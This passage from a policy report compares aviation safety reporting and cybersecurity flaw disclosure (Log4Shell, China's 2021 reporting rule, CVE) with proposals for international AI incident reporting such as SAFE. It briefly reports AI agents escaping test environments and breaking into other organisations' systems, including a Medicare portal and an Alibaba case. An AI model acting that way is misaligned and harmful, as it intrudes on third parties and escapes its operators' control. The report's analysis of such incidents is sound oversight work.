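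Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched data the FAA already held and found 15,214 near misses in just over three years, in which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. A task group found that safety gaps remained 21 months after the collision, including an unresolved conflict over route altitudes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026).

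Aviation offers good evidence that confidential reporting uncovers hazards that would otherwise stay hidden, but much weaker evidence about how many lives it saves.

### Separating AI reports from punishment

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability well, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports, so they suggest building a separate system for each aim. They call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator, and attribute some of the NTSB's success at getting cooperation to its lack of regulatory power.

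CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency would complement mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain events within 72 hours and generally protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. Companies that report AI incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act have no comparable protection, and the authority that receives their reports also enforces the Act. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but an engineer describing an honest mistake is in a different position from one accusing an employer of breaking the law.

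Developers who ask for immunity in exchange for reports are asking for more than airlines get. Aviation rules protect the pilot who admits an error and, to some extent, the evidence investigators collect, but the airline still owes compensation to victims' families. American courts cannot admit an NTSB accident report in a damages suit, though claimants can use the underlying facts. An AI incident reporting system could protect engineers' statements in the same way and leave the company liable for the harm.

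All nine of Wei and Heim's cases also come from one country, where Congress or a regulator can appoint a neutral body such as NASA. No authority above Washington and Beijing can do this for them, so they would have to agree on a neutral body themselves.

### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most developed attempt to copy ASRS for AI. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft on 4 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it.

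Members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report some near misses. Neither good intentions nor a belief that the target was a simulation would excuse them, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) explains. Members would have to:

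- warn affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days;
- preserve the prompts, the agent's record of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that the scheme follows ASRS and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. These comparisons mix two separate parts of aviation safety. ASRS collects accounts from individuals and leaves accidents to others, whereas flight recorders serve accident investigators with legal powers. SAFE would ask companies for evidence about serious failures, as an accident investigator does, but it could not compel them to provide it.

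SAFE also lacks the incentive that makes pilots file reports, since, as Axios notes, it provides no legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role, because governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Nvidia started the alliance behind the proposal and that the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when the draft appeared, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the scheme would not have bound the two companies whose models had prompted it.

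### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined its 962 incidents and found that only 48 had an official response from anyone involved. Most entries rest on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The paper discusses an exception, the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Official transport investigators had published detailed reports on that crash, and a later study drew 24 separate sources of risk from public accounts of it. The case suggests that AI failures can yield the kind of lessons aviation accidents do when someone with access investigates them.

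Investigators have more difficulty arranging access to evidence when it is a trade secret. Boeing's engineers advise crash investigators even though its designs are secret, but flight recorder data covers only what happened on one flight and is little help to anyone who wants to build a 737. An AI agent's full record may expose far more, including its developer's training methods and security weaknesses.

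Sceptics also doubt that AI developers have enough in common to learn from one another. Airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft, so a crack in one plane's wing matters to every airline flying that type. A leading AI company usually runs its own model in data centres it controls, and can change it without telling competitors.

Openly released models weaken this objection, given the cross-border use that Yang described. The maker of a flawed open model cannot repair copies that companies abroad have already downloaded, so those companies would need a warning more than customers of a closed model would. Open models differ from aircraft, however, because aviation authorities know who operates each airliner and can ground it, whereas nobody has a list of everyone running an open model, and many users will have altered their copies. This reply supports sharing warnings about open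 models, but it does much less to justify a full international investigation each time one fails, and it does not apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Medicare incident.

### An Annex 13 inquiry into the Medicare incident

Under rules like those in Annex 13, Australia would have led the inquiry because the portal was there. The United States, home to the model's developer and operator, could have sent a representative. Annex 13 also requires the operator's country to notify the lead country of a serious incident if the lead country does not know about it. The United States would therefore have had to notify Australia, but it could have done so only if OpenAI had told the US government.

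The investigators would have needed evidence from both countries. Australia had the portal's access logs, while OpenAI had the exact version of the model, its instructions, its record of actions and the settings that were supposed to confine it. A reader's comment under Accascina's article describes a similar problem at Alibaba, where staff mistook an escaped agent for an ordinary security breach until they matched firewall times against training records. Alibaba held both sets of records, but in the Medicare case they belonged to organisations on different continents, so in June somebody would have had to order both organisations to preserve their records.

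The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but they do not cover an internal exercise in the United States. An Australian investigator could not compel OpenAI to hand over its records. An American investigator would need that power, staff who could interpret the records, and a rule on which trade secrets a report could include. Engineers would also want to know whether their statements could be used in a criminal case, since unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in both Australia and the United States.

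With all this in place and prompt notification in June, Australia could have had a preliminary report by July. Allies could probably agree on these terms. If the portal had been Chinese, the same rules would have put the Chinese government in charge of an inquiry whose most important evidence was on OpenAI's servers, and the US government would have had to decide how much of that evidence to send.

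## Cybersecurity: disclosing flaws to those who might exploit them

A report that helps a software maker repair a flaw could also help an attacker exploit it. Security researchers manage this risk through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It works well enough that engineers in rival countries regularly help fix each other's software, even though some of their governments collect flaws to use in attacks.

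### From private report to public catalogue

The person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the product's maker, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many makers at once, the finder can turn to a CERT. The first CERT, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, opened in 1988 after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. A CERT finds the right engineers at each company and passes messages between them and the finder. It also tries to get everyone to agree on a release date, because the first company to publish a fix exposes the other companies' customers.

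Until that date, everyone involved keeps the details secret, which is called an embargo. The maker writes and tests a fix, and reserves a CVE identifier so that people will later know they are discussing the same flaw. Ideally, the fix, the CVE entry and a public advisory then come out together.

Finders usually give the maker a deadline, since some makers would otherwise never fix the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first contacts the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

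The time between the report and the fix is the most dangerous, because more and more people know about a weakness that users cannot yet remove. Anyone who learns of it through a leak, a stolen email or a law that entitles them to a copy of the report can attack users who do not know they are exposed. Once the fix is released, users can install it, but some danger remains because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In 2022 attackers did this with VMware's updates within 48 hours, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts.

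A flaw report describes a weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and the product's maker needs it most. An attack report describes what an intruder did to a particular victim and helps other possible victims look for the same intruder.

### Log4Shell: a Chinese engineer warns an American foundation

Log4j is a free component that thousands of other programs use to record their activity. Volunteers maintain it for the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the foundation about a flaw that could let an outsider take control of a computer running Log4j. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, later received the highest severity score, 10 out of 10.

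Apache decided that an embargo was impractical for such widely used software. Its volunteers began reviewing the fix in public on 29 November and had a trial version ready on 6 December. On 9 December, Chen wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, where a Chinese security company had posted a partly redacted picture of a working exploit. Apache brought its release forward and published the fix and the CVE entry on 10 December.

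Five days after the flaw in Log4j became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The fix was available worldwide, but nobody had a list of everyone who used Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, although few victims had to report attacks.

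Alibaba told China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) about the Log4j flaw on 13 December, three days after the public fix. Later that month, Chinese and foreign media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. The ministry would reconsider after six months, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*.

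It is unclear whether Alibaba broke any rule. Chinese law required companies to report flaws in their own products, but the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, noted that the law only "encourages" reports about other people's software. The Board calculated that Alibaba reported the flaw 17 days late if this duty covered Alibaba products that contained Log4j. The Board could not verify the reason for the penalty. A Chinese embassy official told the Board that Alibaba's discovery was "worthy of recognition" and did not mention a penalty.

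Whatever the legal position, other Chinese engineers now have a reason to tell the ministry early. If Alibaba had told it within 48 hours, Chinese officials would have known about Log4Shell two weeks before Apache released the fix.

### Governments that collect flaws

The Chinese rule took effect in September 2021 and requires companies doing business in China to report flaws in their products to MIIT within 48 hours of discovery. Finders may still tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its product, but they may not give unpublished details to anyone else abroad.

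*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. The rule requires MIIT to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national CERT. CNCERT/CC then shares flaw data with partners that include a known military contractor and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The intelligence service also runs a separate database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year.

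These sharing arrangements are documented, but the evidence of how the flaws are then used is less direct. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the intelligence service's mission and past conduct that it "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for use in attacks. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days (flaws for which no fix yet exists) and called the new rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, states as fact that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government.

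The United States also keeps some flaws secret to use in attacks. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) asks whether it can obtain enough of them to compete with China. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in 2017, agencies decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw that the government has found or bought. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (Recorded Future) notes that the process generally favours disclosure. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept.

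Keeping flaws secret can go badly wrong. The National Security Agency (NSA) exploited a flaw in Windows for years, according to former officials, before Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The following month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. North Korean hackers then built the tool into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May.

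The main difference is that American agencies have to find or buy flaws, while Chinese law requires companies to report them to the government. A foreign company that tells a Chinese partner about an unrepaired flaw therefore has to consider that the partner may have to report it.

Microsoft gives partner security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups. At least a dozen Chinese companies had been receiving details of flaws 24 hours or more before the public, and Microsoft investigated whether one of its partners had leaked them.

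Microsoft then restricted early access in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Partners there no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. They instead get a general written description when the fix comes out, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft has not publicly established that a leak took place, and its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories". But it had already accused a Chinese partner of breaking a confidentiality agreement in 2012 and suspected at least two more of leaks in 2021.

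### What rivals still share

Rival countries still use the CVE catalogue. Huawei in China and Kaspersky in Russia assign CVE identifiers under the same rules as American companies. Using the catalogue requires little trust, because everyone can read an entry at the same time and test the software to see whether the flaw is real. If the maker has already issued a fix, publication gives no government a head start over the others.

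American policy has also reduced cooperation. Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier Atlantic Council research that found some foreign firms reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist. International AI incident reporting could face the same problem if export controls made engineers unsure what they were allowed to tell Chinese colleagues.

In May 2024, the United Nations opened a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents, which member states including the United States, China and Russia had agreed to create. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to contact, and the UN sends test messages to check that they respond. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The directory is a modest confidence-building measure, since governments can use it to find whom to call but it does not oblige them to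 share information. An AI version would be cheap to set up and would at least help officials find the right person in another government.

### The system in 2026

CVE serves the whole world, but only the US government has ever funded it, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out. On 15 April 2025, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, confirmed that its federal funding would lapse the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles US civilian cyber defence, extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

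Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove its expiry date, and that the programme appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The catalogue still depends on one government, however, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to share the cost and the decisions.

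The larger problem now is the number of new flaws. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a mid-September forecast of 96,000 new CVEs for all of 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had already counted more than 100,000 by 13 November and attributed most of the new flaws to searches with AI. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled as well.

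Some of the reports are also false. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one source and found that an AI had invented 54 of them, yet these had reached the US government's official database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

Companies have to install the fixes too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that an Anthropic model had found. Hurried repairs can cause new failures, and Hendrix and Faler suggest that such repairs may have contributed to a run of outages in November, including one at the NSA.

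A government channel for AI incidents would handle far fewer reports, but it would still need people who could tell real reports from convincing fakes before alerting a minister.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller information within 72. The final report on a flaw is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour report. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that makers submit one online form, which goes to the agency and to the national response teams in the countries where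 the product is available. Circulation of a report can be delayed in exceptional circumstances.

In 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that this duty would give many government bodies a running list of unrepaired flaws. But the Act is narrower than the Chinese rule because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows. A European agency would therefore gain less from misusing a report, and the maker's other customers need the warning more urgently.

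### When the flaw is in an AI model

Researchers can report a weakness in an AI model privately, as they would a flaw in software such as Log4j, but three differences make disclosure harder. First, a weakness in one developer's model may also affect its competitors' models, because developers use similar training methods and overlapping data, and many companies adapt the same open models. Second, the weakness may have no complete fix, because the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a faulty line of code. More training may only make the problem rarer. Third, a report of what a model did may reveal an ability that a rival did not know was possible.

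An embargo works because it ends when the fix is ready. If a complete fix never arrives, the people who know about the weakness must either keep it secret indefinitely or publish it even though users cannot repair it. Developers of closed models can at least update them for every customer at once, but unrepaired copies of open models would remain in use for years, as unpatched copies of Log4j have.

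*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a disclosure system for AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, and developers would promise not to sue those who followed agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw, much as a CERT does. The proposal covers safety problems as well as security ones. The system would work best among companies that trust the same centre, and OpenAI and Alibaba would probably not trust the same one with an unrepaired flaw.

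In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first and add other kinds of harm later. Companies are reluctant to record harm to users because the victims' lawyers could obtain the records. Security reporting is politically easier because governments already have CVE and established disclosure practices, and people broadly accept that it serves both companies and the public. McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define kinds of AI incidents and flaws and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

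This is good advice for a government dealing with its own companies, but less so for one dealing with a rival. The US and Chinese governments each want to know about weaknesses in the other's systems, so the security reports they can most easily collect from their own companies may be the hardest to share with each other. By contrast, a report that a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice could embarrass its developer but would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

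According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could still hinder it. Microsoft already gives its Chinese partners general descriptions of flaws. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without explaining the flaw. An AI notice could similarly state what kind of system is affected, how serious the problem is and what signs operators should look for.

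However, a Chinese engineer might not learn enough from such a notice to test for the weakness, while a hostile reader would still learn that one exists. How much a report helps its recipient mount an attack depends on what the recipient already knows and how soon the sender can protect its own systems. Once an American developer has protected its models, it can tell Beijing much more at little risk.

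Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the US–China incident channel does not require strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that the two countries share vulnerabilities. But Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore notes that the plan leaves out the private sector (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and most of the engineers who could fix a shared vulnerability work for companies. By contrast, Chen could email Apache directly, without asking two governments to pass on the message.

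Suppose an American laboratory discovers a weakness that also affects a popular Chinese open model. If it tells the Chinese developer, the developer may have to inform MIIT within 48 hours, assuming the 2021 rule covers AI models. If the laboratory says nothing until its own models are safe, the Chinese model and the American companies that use it stay exposed.
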